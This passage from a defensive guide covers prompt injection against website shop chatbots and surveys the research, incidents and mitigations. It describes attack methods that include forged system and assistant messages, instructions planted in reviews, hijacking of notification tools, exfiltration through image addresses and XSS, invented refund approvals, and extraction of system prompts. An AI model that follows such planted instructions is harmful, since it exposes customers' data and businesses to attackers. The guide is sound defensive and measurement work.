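Even after markers are removed, a reviewer can still claim in ordinary words that the text comes from the user. Ye and colleagues found that such claims can also mislead a model. A filter can't list every possible wording.

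### How newer models behave

The models in the Santa Barbara experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and providers have since trained their models much harder against indirect injection. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that can plant text in, for example, a file, a web page banner, an email or a tool's output, and trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks it produced. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the attack success rates in OpenAI's indirect tests as 3.77% for the main model, Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the cheaper Terra and Luna. A small shop therefore doesn't seem to lose protection by picking a cheaper model.

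OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further fall to 0.21%. In an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with up to 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test of Anthropic's models, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two companies may not have used the same set of attacks, so these figures don't show which company's models are safer.

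Google's models were the weakest in the 2025 experiment, but they may no longer be. PromptArmor, a security vendor, advertises its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only one known to have recorded a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. This is a marketing claim, but it would make little sense if Gemini 4 were still easy to attack.

These results offer little reassurance about a plugin that puts reviews in the system prompt. OpenAI's indirect tests deliver the attack through a tool, where the model has been trained to disregard instructions. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions. A model that follows system messages this reliably may follow instructions in a review just as reliably if the plugin puts the review in the system prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the Santa Barbara experiment on these models.

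There is also evidence that putting untrusted text in the tool role can make models more vulnerable to injection. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tested language models that judged other models' answers, with each untrusted answer placed either in an ordinary message or in the result of a made-up tool call. Automated attackers searched for text that would win a good verdict for a worthless answer. In 60 comparisons across seven models and three tasks, the tool version was more vulnerable in 29, less vulnerable in one, and not clearly different in the other 30.

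Putting the answer in a tool result instead of a user message had the strongest effect when the model had to mark a maths answer right or wrong. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 57% of the time when the answer was in a user message and 91% when it was in a tool result. When the prompt also warned against trusting the answer, GPT-5.4 failed 2% of the time with the answer in a user message and 63% with it in a tool result.

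Many of the successful attacks claimed that the answer had already been checked. Gros and Gleave suspect that models believe such claims more readily in a tool result because tools usually supply accurate information during training. Putting text in the tool role may therefore make a model less likely to follow instructions in it but more likely to believe its factual claims. At the stove shop, this should help against a review that tells the chatbot to search for a rival, but perhaps not against one that gives a false burn time and says the manufacturer has confirmed it.

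Gros and Gleave tested judging tasks rather than shop chatbots, and most of the models they tested used little or no reasoning. When they replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with medium reasoning, the attacks' success rate in the tool version fell from 97% to 27%. The Santa Barbara experiment is much closer to a shop's situation, so the tool role remains the better default, but it needs testing with false claims as well as planted instructions.

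### A recommended procedure

For a developer who controls how the plugin builds the message list, the evidence supports these steps:

1. Leave unapproved outsider content out of the knowledge base where possible, and keep the rest in separate passages from the owner's text.
2. Remove role markers and copies of the plugin's own tags from every passage. On an open-weight model, check the encoded tokens as well.
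3. Define a knowledge-base search as a tool and return the passages as its result, in the tool role. Never add them to the system prompt.
4. Enclose each passage in tags, and explain in the system prompt that the tagged text is reference material. Drop the tags for any model on which they make attacks more successful.
5. Use a hardened system prompt.
6. Read the final message list in the provider's logs, then test it with a harmless planted instruction and a harmless false claim. Repeat both tests after every change of model.

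An owner who uses a commercial plugin can do only the first, the fifth and part of the sixth, and must ask the company about the others.

Kaya and colleagues report that about 5 to 10% of attacks still succeed with the tool role and a hardened prompt. In their detailed results, attacks succeeded in 35 of 440 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 20 of the 35 successful attacks, GPT-4.1 mini for nine and Gemini 2.5 Flash for six. No attacks succeeded against the other eight models in 40 runs each, although a model with a true attack success rate of 7% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of that result. Enclosing the retrieved text in tags stopped all the attacks on GPT-4.1 mini but increased successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro from five in 20 runs to 15 in 20.

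Better models have probably reduced this rate, but rearranging the messages can't eliminate it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data in the same internal space without an enforced separation. An owner should expect a planted review to succeed occasionally and give the chatbot only tools whose misuse the business could tolerate.

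## Limiting what the chatbot's tools and output can do

The harm prompt injection can do through a tool depends mostly on the code around the tool. Even if the same attack can fool the model in both cases, one notification tool might let the hijacked chatbot post any text to everyone in the company, while another lets it post only one of two fixed messages to a single channel.

### Which tools chatbots have

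Six of the 17 plugins in the Santa Barbara study supported tools by April 2025, including the two most widely used. Few site owners had switched tools on. P1 had 144 chatbots with active tools, on less than 2% of the sites using the plugin, but it had introduced the feature only in February.

Kaya and colleagues found 43 chatbots using the web search service Tavily, 40 using the appointment service Calendly and 10 sending notifications through Slack. A hijacked Calendly tool can do little, because it only shows public booking links. The 42 chatbots with custom tools are more worrying because, judging by their metadata, those tools could query databases, look up orders, recover passwords and write emails. The researchers didn't test the custom tools, since that would have meant probing live systems, but they expect them to be at least as vulnerable as the ready-made ones.

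They could list the tools without talking to the chatbots because P1 left the information in the chat window's HTML, where attackers can read it too. During a conversation, P1's web traffic also revealed each tool's arguments and its raw result, before the model had processed it. If an order lookup returns a customer's full record and the chatbot mentions only the delivery date, a leak like this exposes the rest of the record. A tool should return only the fields needed for the answer.

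### Hijacking a notification tool

Kaya and colleagues tested tool hijacking by giving the water-bottle chatbot the Slack notification tool from P1 and leaving P1's default instructions almost unchanged. The model supplies a channel and a topic, and the tool posts a message saying someone has mentioned that topic in the chat. The owner's instructions named one channel and two topics (the brand's name and purchases).

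The attacker wanted to post to a different channel, which the whole organisation could read, with a malicious web address in place of the topic. Staff could easily mistake the post for a genuine alert. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model called the tool with both the wrong channel and the malicious address. They used the same 11 models and three system prompts as before and ran each combination ten times. The table combines the results for the three prompts.

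| Provider | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Typed as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5 models) | 43% | 25% | 1% |
| Anthropic (3 models) | Not accepted | 88% | 36% |
| Google (3 models) | Not accepted | 99% | 100% |

The paper's text gives a range of 20 to 100% for typed attacks, but its detailed results put OpenAI's models at 0 to 2%.

Typed attacks succeeded in all 120 runs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Gemini models, but in only four of 210 runs on the other seven models. Protecting the conversation history therefore makes a large difference on some models and none on others. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every typed attack but failed in all 30 runs with a forged assistant message, whereas the Gemini models failed without any forgery.

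Hardening the system prompt had almost eliminated typed task hijacking, but it did not reduce tool misuse. Typed attacks succeeded in an average of 3.7 or 3.8 of ten runs with every prompt. With forged assistant messages, the average rose from 4.8 with the insecure prompt to 6.7 with the hardened prompt and 7.1 with the hardened prompt that also banned programming. GPT-4o never misused the tool under the insecure prompt, but under both hardened prompts it did so in all ten runs with a forged system message.

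The hardened prompts probably didn't help because they tell the chatbot to refuse unrelated tasks, and sending notifications is part of its job. The attack changes only the notifications' destination and content. That doesn't explain why attacks succeeded more often. The prompts came from different templates, so a difference in wording other than strictness may be responsible.

Newer models may do better, but an owner still can't infer from a chatbot's refusal to write Python code that its tools are safe.

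### Hardening the tool's own instructions

Kaya and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the tools' instructions. It added general rules, such as ignoring any request to change a tool's arguments, and specific ones, such as using only the channel and topics that the owner had listed. When they repeated their experiments, attack success rates fell by 40 to 75%, so the remaining rate depended on how high it had been before.

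| Success rate before | After a 40% reduction | After a 75% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 25% |
| 10% | 6% | 2.5% |

Even the lowest of these success rates is worrying for a tool that any visitor can use. If each attempt has an independent 2.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. At 25% per attempt, the chance is 94%. The researchers report only an overall range, so an owner can't tell how much a particular model would benefit. The reviewers' doubt about attacks adapted to the study's defences also applies here.

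The rewriting is still worthwhile because it takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing. P1 and P6 let site owners edit the instructions for their ready-made tools, so those owners needn't wait for the plugin company to do it. P1's defaults were still insecure when the study appeared, even though its developer had strengthened its system prompts.

### Putting the limits in code

Tool instructions influence which calls the model requests. The plugin's server decides which calls it carries out, and a limit there holds even when an attack has completely fooled the model. The notification tool could work in either of these ways:

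| | The model writes free text | The server fixes the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Any channel the model names | Always the owner's notification channel |
| Topic | Any text | "Brand" or "purchase" |
| Message | Includes the model's text | A sentence the developer wrote for each topic |
| Result of the attack | A malicious link reaches the whole organisation | The server rejects the call |

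In the second version, the attacker cannot carry out this attack because no valid call contains a web address or a different channel. This remains true if the owner switches to another model.

The server itself has to enforce the list of two permitted topics, because a list that appears only in the tool's description is an instruction the model may ignore. A Slack credential that can post to just one channel adds a second limit in case the server's check has a bug.

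A visitor can still trigger valid notifications repeatedly until staff stop reading the channel. The server could limit each conversation to one notification per topic. It could also set an hourly limit for the whole site, since an attacker can keep opening new conversations. Once the site reaches that limit, the server could periodically post a count of the alerts it has held back. Otherwise an attacker could hide a real customer's enquiry by using up the limit.

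This tool barely needs a language model, because ordinary code can look for the brand's name in a visitor's message. The model helps only when the wording is less predictable, such as when a visitor asks for "two of the blue ones" without mentioning a purchase.

### Looking up an order

An order lookup can't rely on a short fixed list, because every customer has different orders. The limit has to come from who is asking. Suppose a visitor has signed in to the stove shop as customer c. The model may supply an order number, o, but not a name, email address or account number. The server takes c from the login session and returns the order only if

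owner(o) = c

A visitor might get the model to request a stranger's order by claiming to manage the shop. The server would return nothing because the order belongs to someone else. It should respond the same way to an order number that doesn't exist, so that nobody can discover valid numbers by trying them.

General-purpose plugins have the extra problem that the plugin company's server has no record of who is signed in to the shop. Visitors can edit any message sent by a script in the page, so the shop's own server should sign a short statement of the customer's identity, which the plugin's server can check much as it would a signed conversation history. For guest orders, the tool could email the order details to the address stored with the order and show nothing in the chat.

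The ownership check doesn't protect a customer from a planted review. If a signed-in customer asks about a stove and a review makes the chatbot change their delivery address, the request passes the check because it comes from the customer's own account. Tools that change something therefore need a confirmation step outside the conversation, such as a button on the page. The server should generate the description beside the button from the call it is about to carry out, because an attack can make a description written by the model misleading.

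A review could also make the chatbot look up the customer's orders when the customer hasn't asked it to. The attacker then needs a way to get the information out, such as a web search query or an image address in the reply.

### Missing checks in real systems

Attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts in 2026 because a server lacked this kind of check. Meta's AI support assistant could send password-reset links to people who had lost access to their accounts. Attackers asked it to send the link for someone else's account to an email address they controlled. In *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta blames "a separate code path" that failed to compare this address with the one on the account. Two-factor authentication kept attackers out of accounts that used it.

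Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) reports that the takeovers began around 17 April. Meta discovered them on 31 May and has notified 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* notes that this figure may overstate the number hacked, because some of those people may have reset their own passwords. Attackers reportedly took over the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, among others.

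The fault was a missing check, not prompt injection, although Whittaker describes the attackers as tricking the chatbot. The attackers made an ordinary support request with a false claim about whose account it was, and didn't need to override any instructions. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could have sent the same link. Meta switched the tool off on the day it found the problem, cancelled the outstanding links and promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool.

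Customer-service agents at other companies have had both kinds of fault. Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug bounty company Intigriti presented a collection of these faults at the security conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) write in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the work earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends.

| What the attacker achieved | Missing check | Role of prompt injection |
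|---|---|---|
| Received a customer's data by forging the sender of an email | The agent didn't properly verify the sender | None |
| Got extra guesses at a verification code | The server treated different spellings of one email address as separate addresses | None |
| Read another customer's profile | The agent put an email address into a web request without encoding it | None |
| Obtained a $4,200 refund | Nothing confirmed that staff had approved it | The email contained an invented earlier approval |
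| Obtained a login code sent to the support inbox | The agent could contact any web address | An earlier email contained instructions for handling the code |
| Added instructions to the knowledge base | The site allowed a username that matched a page the crawler trusts | The user's profile contained the instructions |

These are selected examples of successful attacks, so they don't show how common such faults are. An auditor should separate the first three faults, which are ordinary programming errors that better models would not fix, from the invented approval, which is a form of history forging by email. The remedy for the invented approval is to record approvals in a database that the server checks before paying a refund.

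Limits on guessing also have to apply per account rather than per conversation. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe attackers who use up their attempts in the chat and then continue through an automated phone line, where each new call restarts the process.

They are also sceptical of human approval. An email can contain a formatted version, which staff see, and a plain-text version with different content, which the agent reads. An image can also change depending on whether a person or an agent requests it. Someone who approves a refund after reading such an email may be approving something they have not seen. The approval screen should show the recipient, the amount and the order exactly as the server will process them.

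### Choosing actions before reading outsiders' text

Another approach is to make the model choose its actions before it reads anything an outsider wrote. A planted review can then affect the wording of an answer, but it can't start a new action.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes six designs that limit what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. In the strictest, the model only matches a request to an action on a fixed list and never sees the results. At the stove shop, the model would recognise a question about a delivery, and the server would show the order's status directly to the visitor. In a more flexible design, the model plans its tool calls first, and nothing it reads later can add one. Another design uses one model that can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second that reads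 that text but has no tools.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues extended the two-model design in CaMeL, a system they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a signed-in customer asks the shop's chatbot to email them a summary of a stove's reviews. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

1. The first model sees the request but not the reviews. It writes a short program that fetches the reviews, summarises them and emails the summary to the customer.
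2. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the summary, the second model reads the reviews and writes it.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against rules that the developer has written.

If a review contains an instruction to send the summary to a different address, the program has no step that would carry it out. The program takes the address from the customer's account, and the model that read the review can't call the email tool.

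The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email, making payments and booking travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

CaMeL leaves two risks that matter to a shop. A review can still make the second model write a false summary. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which makes sense for a personal assistant but not for a public chatbot. A hostile visitor can ask for a harmful action, and if the first model writes a program to carry it out, only the server's limits on each tool can stop it.

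A small plugin company would probably struggle to maintain such a system. It would need the interpreter, two models and a set of rules for every tool, including the custom tools that site owners write. But a developer can get part of the benefit by changing the order of requests:

1. Send the model the owner's instructions, the conversation and the visitor's question. Make the tools available, but include no retrieved passages.
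2. Let the model request the tools it needs, including a search of the knowledge base.
3. Check and run those requests, then return the results in the tool role.
4. Switch off the tools while the model writes its answer, and reject any call it still makes.

This arrangement would have stopped the planted comment from making the water-bottle chatbot search for a rival brand, because the model had to read the comment before it ran that search. The arrangement needs no second model or interpreter.

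The drawback is that the chatbot can't use one result to choose its next action. For example, it couldn't find a stove's part number on the product page and then check the stock for that part. A developer could use the plugin's existing logs to find which sequences like this visitors commonly need, and combine each one into a single tool.

The server should remove the retrieved passages from the message list once the answer is complete, because otherwise the model will read them again before it next chooses a tool. The answer has to stay, however, and it could contain an instruction that a review made the model repeat. This simpler design therefore reduces the risk that a review will influence later actions but does not eliminate it.

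### Replies that become code

A chatbot without tools can still do damage if a browser treats its replies as code. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (August 2025) described this fault in Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, which used GPT-4.

The researchers sent the chatbot one message of about 400 characters, which began with an ordinary product question and asked for the answer in HTML. The answer contained an image that could not load, along with code for the browser to run when the image failed. That code sent the browser's session cookies, which keep a user logged in, to a server the researchers controlled.

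At first this exposed only the researchers' own cookies. But Lenovo's server stored the reply in the conversation history, so if an attacker then asked for a human, the support agent's browser would open the conversation and run the same code. With the agent's cookie, the attacker could enter the support system without a password. Cybernews warns that attackers might have installed backdoors or reached other computers on the network, but its researchers did not attempt this. Lenovo fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

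The security company Quarkslab found a similar series of faults in a client's live system and published a reconstruction that uses a fictional medical assistant. The auditors first noticed that the chatbot's replies could display images from any website. An image's address can carry data, so when the browser fetched an image, it could send a summary of a patient's records to an attacker. The patient would have to send the chatbot a message supplied by the attacker for this to work.

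They then found that replies could contain working JavaScript. On its own, this affected only the person who had prompted the reply. However, scripts could read the login cookie, and the server let any signed-in user open any conversation. An attacker could therefore send an administrator a link to a conversation containing the malicious reply. If the administrator opened it, the attacker gained the administrator's session and control of the whole platform.

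Prompt injection supplied the code in both cases, but the damage depended on ordinary web faults that developers know how to fix. Quarkslab mainly recommends treating the model as untrusted and validating and encoding every reply.

A website chatbot's replies have to be sanitised everywhere they appear. Besides the chat window, that includes the plugin's dashboard, where owners read conversations and a malicious reply could run code in the browser of someone with far more access than a visitor.

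| Protection | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Display replies as plain text, with a short list of permitted formatting | HTML in a reply becoming part of the page |
| Load no images from outside the shop's own website | Data leaving in an image's address |
| Set a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser where scripts and images may come from | Many of the scripts and images that get past the first two protections |
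| Mark login cookies as unreadable by scripts | Theft of the cookie if a script does run |
| Check who owns a conversation before showing it | One user sending another a link to a malicious reply |

Replies should be encoded when they are displayed, because a stored reply may later appear in a web page, an email or a Slack message, and each has its own special characters. An auditor can test the encoding by asking the chatbot to put an HTML bold tag around one word. If the word appears in bold and the tag disappears, the page may be interpreting HTML from the model. The auditor should repeat the test in the dashboard. Some chat windows deliberately allow bold text, so if the word appears in bold, the auditor should check the code.

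Many chatbots will email a transcript of the conversation. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found one that an attacker could use to send phishing messages from the company's real support address. Encoding wouldn't stop this, because a phishing message can be plain text. The server should send transcripts only to an address that the visitor has confirmed, and limit how many it sends.

### Closing the routes by which data leaves

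Blocking outgoing requests can keep private data from an attacker even after an injection has succeeded. OpenAI does this in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT. Personal accounts did not yet have the setting when Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covered it in February. OpenAI extended it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June.

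OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says the mode "deterministically disables" certain tools, so the restriction doesn't depend on the model's judgment. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. It also can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the loss of usefulness significant, since the setting also switches off agent mode and deep research.

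Lockdown Mode does not stop injected text from reaching the model or making an answer wrong. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that data could still escape through connected apps or an unforeseen combination of features. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that a flaw in the ChatGPT application later let researchers get around the restrictions until OpenAI fixed it.

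The setting protects people who use ChatGPT, so a plugin company has to build its own version for website chatbots. At the stove shop, allowing an order lookup and a web search in the same conversation is risky because a search query can send a customer's address to an outside service. The server could turn off web search as soon as an order lookup returns anything, and keep it off until the visitor starts a new conversation. During that time, it could also limit links in replies to the shop's own pages.

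OpenAI also advises administrators to consider who can see the effect of an action when they decide which apps to allow. It considers a write action riskier if an attacker might be able to read the result. By that test, a tool that posts to a private staff channel is safer than one that posts answers on the shop's public question page, where an attacker could read whatever an injection had made the chatbot reveal.

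## Measuring attacks on the deployed chatbot

Some attacks will succeed even with correct roles, a secure history and limited tools, so the site owner needs to know roughly how many. Model providers publish attack success rates, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result under stated conditions. The rate on a real site can be much higher. Providers' tests usually confine the attacker to the user or tool role and label every message correctly. Many use attacks written in advance or allow only a few attempts, and none includes a particular plugin's tools and default settings.

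### Attacks with false labels

OpenAI's near-perfect scores for GPT-6 Astra apply only to plugins that send visitors' messages in the user role and reviews as tool output. If a plugin accepts a forged system message, the attacker no longer has to override a higher-priority instruction, so the direct-injection score can't be used to estimate how often the attack would work.

Kaya and colleagues call this a distribution shift, meaning the model receives inputs unlike those in its training and tests. The training examples don't include false labels, so the resistance that providers measured with correct labels may disappear. Kaya and colleagues compare this with older failures in computer security, where defenders trained and tested a system only under the conditions they expected.

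The data strongly support the claim that resistance measured with correct labels doesn't carry over to forged ones. On OpenAI's five models, the prompt-extraction attack worked in 87 of 150 runs when sent as a forged system message and in six of 150 when typed by the user. The explanation is less certain, because providers don't publish their training data and outsiders can't check what the examples leave out. A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to obey system messages and a forged one looks exactly like a real one.

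Neither explanation fits every model. All 87 successes came from 90 runs on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini never revealed its prompt when given a forged system message, but did so in 10 of 30 runs with a forged assistant message.

If the cause is unfamiliar input, providers could solve the problem by adding forged histories to the training. If the cause is obedience, more training would help little, because a model can't refuse forged system messages without also refusing some genuine ones. Nobody has tested this training yet, so an owner should assume that only the plugin can fix the labels, and should ignore the provider's published rate until the plugin has fixed them.

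### How many runs are enough

Kaya and colleagues ran each combination of model, prompt and role ten times. That is enough to reveal a large difference between two designs, but not to show that an attack rarely works. If an attack fails in all n runs, the highest true success rate that is still plausible, using a one-sided 95% bound, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
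|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

An auditor who sees no successes in ten runs therefore can't rule out an attack that works a quarter of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a success, or 473 runs if the test plan allows one success.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes even more runs when the difference between them is small. An auditor needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new system prompt has cut the attack success rate from 10% to 5%.

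A low rate per attempt also adds up. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. On a public website, an attacker can usually try again by opening a new chat. With a planted review, the attacker doesn't have to return, because each question a visitor asks about that stove is another attempt.

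### When attempts are not independent

Suppose an attacker has 20 wordings, one of which always works on the stove shop's chatbot while the other 19 never do. A wording picked at random has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts depends on which wordings the attacker tries.

| What the attacker does in 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Picks one wording at random and repeats it | 5% |
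| Picks a wording at random each time | 64% |
| Tries each wording once | 100% |

Real results show the same kind of dependence. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, and VentureBeat reports figures from the model's system card (the safety report published with it). Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight, and failure after 200 would have been practically impossible. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so an attack that had failed often failed again when repeated.

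Plugins typically set the model's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary, to 0 or 0.2, while Kaya and colleagues used 0.5. At 0, a model gives nearly the same reply to the same input, so testing one wording 299 times reveals little more than testing it once. An auditor therefore needs many different wordings as well as many runs.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than any calculation based on a fixed success rate predicts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. Reported attack success rates were near zero in the original tests of most of these defences, but the adapted attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The original tests had mainly measured how well the defences handled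 attacks written before the attacker had seen them.

Fixed tests also go out of date as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that their scores are too close to perfect to show further progress. OpenAI has dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a score can depend on the test. Sol failed 3.77% of OpenAI's automated indirect attacks. OpenAI also gave it a browsing task in a closed environment with a simulated message board, where earlier posts urged it to do things such as disclose private information. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to draw out bad behaviour. Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of samples, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A message board is closer to a shop's review page than most of the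 environments in these tests, although Sol was acting as an agent, not a sales assistant.

Public contests attract many people who adapt their attacks as they go. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou describes a contest on Gray Swan's platform in which participants attacked 50 agents from ten laboratories. The reported attack success rate was 100% when counting targets that eventually failed, while about one in every 25 chats produced a policy violation. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so changing the model doesn't necessarily stop a known attack.

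In a later contest on indirect injection, Gray Swan counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rule leaves out some attacks that matter to a shop, such as one that makes its chatbot openly recommend a rival's stove.

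Gray Swan's most recent contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which produced a break. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so these rates do not measure prompt injection alone. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, broke anything, so an owner who spends an afternoon attacking the shop's chatbot without success may just lack the skill to break it. The supply of skilled attackers is also growing, since Gray Swan's relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

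Adaptive attackers can do well using only user messages. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave each of 363 models a random 16-character code in its system prompt and told it never to reveal the code. An AI agent, guided by a person, then tried to persuade each model to reveal its code, and succeeded with 296 of them (82%). The other 67 were still in the queue or had been discarded, so the 82% is a share of the whole catalogue and doesn't mean that the remaining 18% are safe.

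That result is compatible with Astra's score of 99.99% against direct attacks, because OpenAI measured the share of attempts that failed, while Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted every model that revealed the code at least once. Their catalogue also includes many cheap and specialised models that may not have been trained to follow the instruction hierarchy. The code was meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal a real password.

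### Missing tools, old models and other languages

A model's task can affect whether attacks succeed as much as the choice of model does. Claude Opus 4.6 failed often when it operated a graphical interface but resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Neither environment resembles a shop's chatbot with an order lookup and a notification tool.

The tests also measure different kinds of harm. Gray Swan's benchmark for GPT-6 Astra covered data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised financial transactions. A chatbot that writes free Python code or promotes a competitor would pass. A published rate can therefore be too low for a shop because it leaves out such failures, or too high because it counts harms, such as deleting files, that a chatbot without tools can't cause.

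Tests of complete applications are rarer. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite one from 2023, in which researchers attacked 36 commercial applications and found 31 vulnerable. The models are long out of date, but the test included each application's own instructions and software, which a model provider can't reproduce.

Some sites run older models than their owners may realise. When Kaya and colleagues checked 200 chatbot websites by hand, two of the broken chatbots had failed because the provider had withdrawn the model. Those sites had presumably kept the same model since installation. The latest system card can't be used to assess a chatbot whose settings date from 2024.

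A test conducted only in English leaves out attacks in other languages, which attackers can easily try. The chatbot websites in the Santa Barbara study used 93 languages, and 19% of the sites were in a language other than English, Spanish, German, French or Portuguese. Kaya and colleagues note that in languages with little training data, models tend to be weaker and more likely to comply with malicious requests. An attacker can also switch languages on an English site. Of the 300 codes that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' agent obtained (including four from models released later), 170 involved a switch to another language, most often French. This doesn't prove that the switch caused the failure, because the agent kept changing tactics until something worked.

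### Published figures for current models

The table gives recent results and their test conditions. The Astra figures come from its system card. Those for the cheaper GPT-6 models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The last row comes from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's review of the Claude Fable 5 system card.

| Model and date | Attack success rate | Attacker | Software around the model |
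|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 0.21% | OpenAI's automated attacker | An agent that reads third-party content |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 8.5% within 15 attempts | 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's contests earlier in 2026 | Agents for coding, computer use and other tools, with OpenAI's safeguards on |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | 2.87% | OpenAI's automated attacker | An agent that reads third-party content |
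| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | 4.20% | OpenAI's automated attacker | An agent that reads third-party content |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 0.41% | An adaptive attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario | A coding agent |

None of these tests involved a website plugin, a forged history or a review in the system prompt.

The two Astra figures differ by a factor of 40, partly because one is an average over attacks and the other is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries. The attackers differ too. OpenAI's internal test uses the same kind of automated attacker that OpenAI trains its models against. For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI produced half the prompts with an attacker that it had kept out of training, but its card doesn't mention doing this for prompt injection. Gray Swan's attacks come from people outside the company, so 8.5% is the better starting point for an owner who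 expects persistent attackers.

Luna's failure rate on the indirect test is 20 times Astra's, and small shops are more likely to choose Luna. In the previous generation, GPT-5.6, the cheaper models resisted indirect injection as well as the main model did. OpenAI warns against direct comparisons between system cards because its tests change, but a gap as large as the one between Luna and Astra is a reason to check the figure for the exact model a plugin uses.

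These rows already lag behind the models on sale, and an owner can't assume that a newer version will keep its predecessor's score. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Gray Swan's tracker added reports on GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and several Gemini 4 models that month. Anthropic published the Claude Fable 5.1 *System Card* (2026) in September. Comparable injection rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are hard to find. The PromptArmor benchmark that recorded a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

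### How far to trust the Santa Barbara rates

The Santa Barbara experiments tested conditions closer to those of a shop's chatbot than any system card does, but their rates could also overstate or understate the risk to an owner's chatbot.

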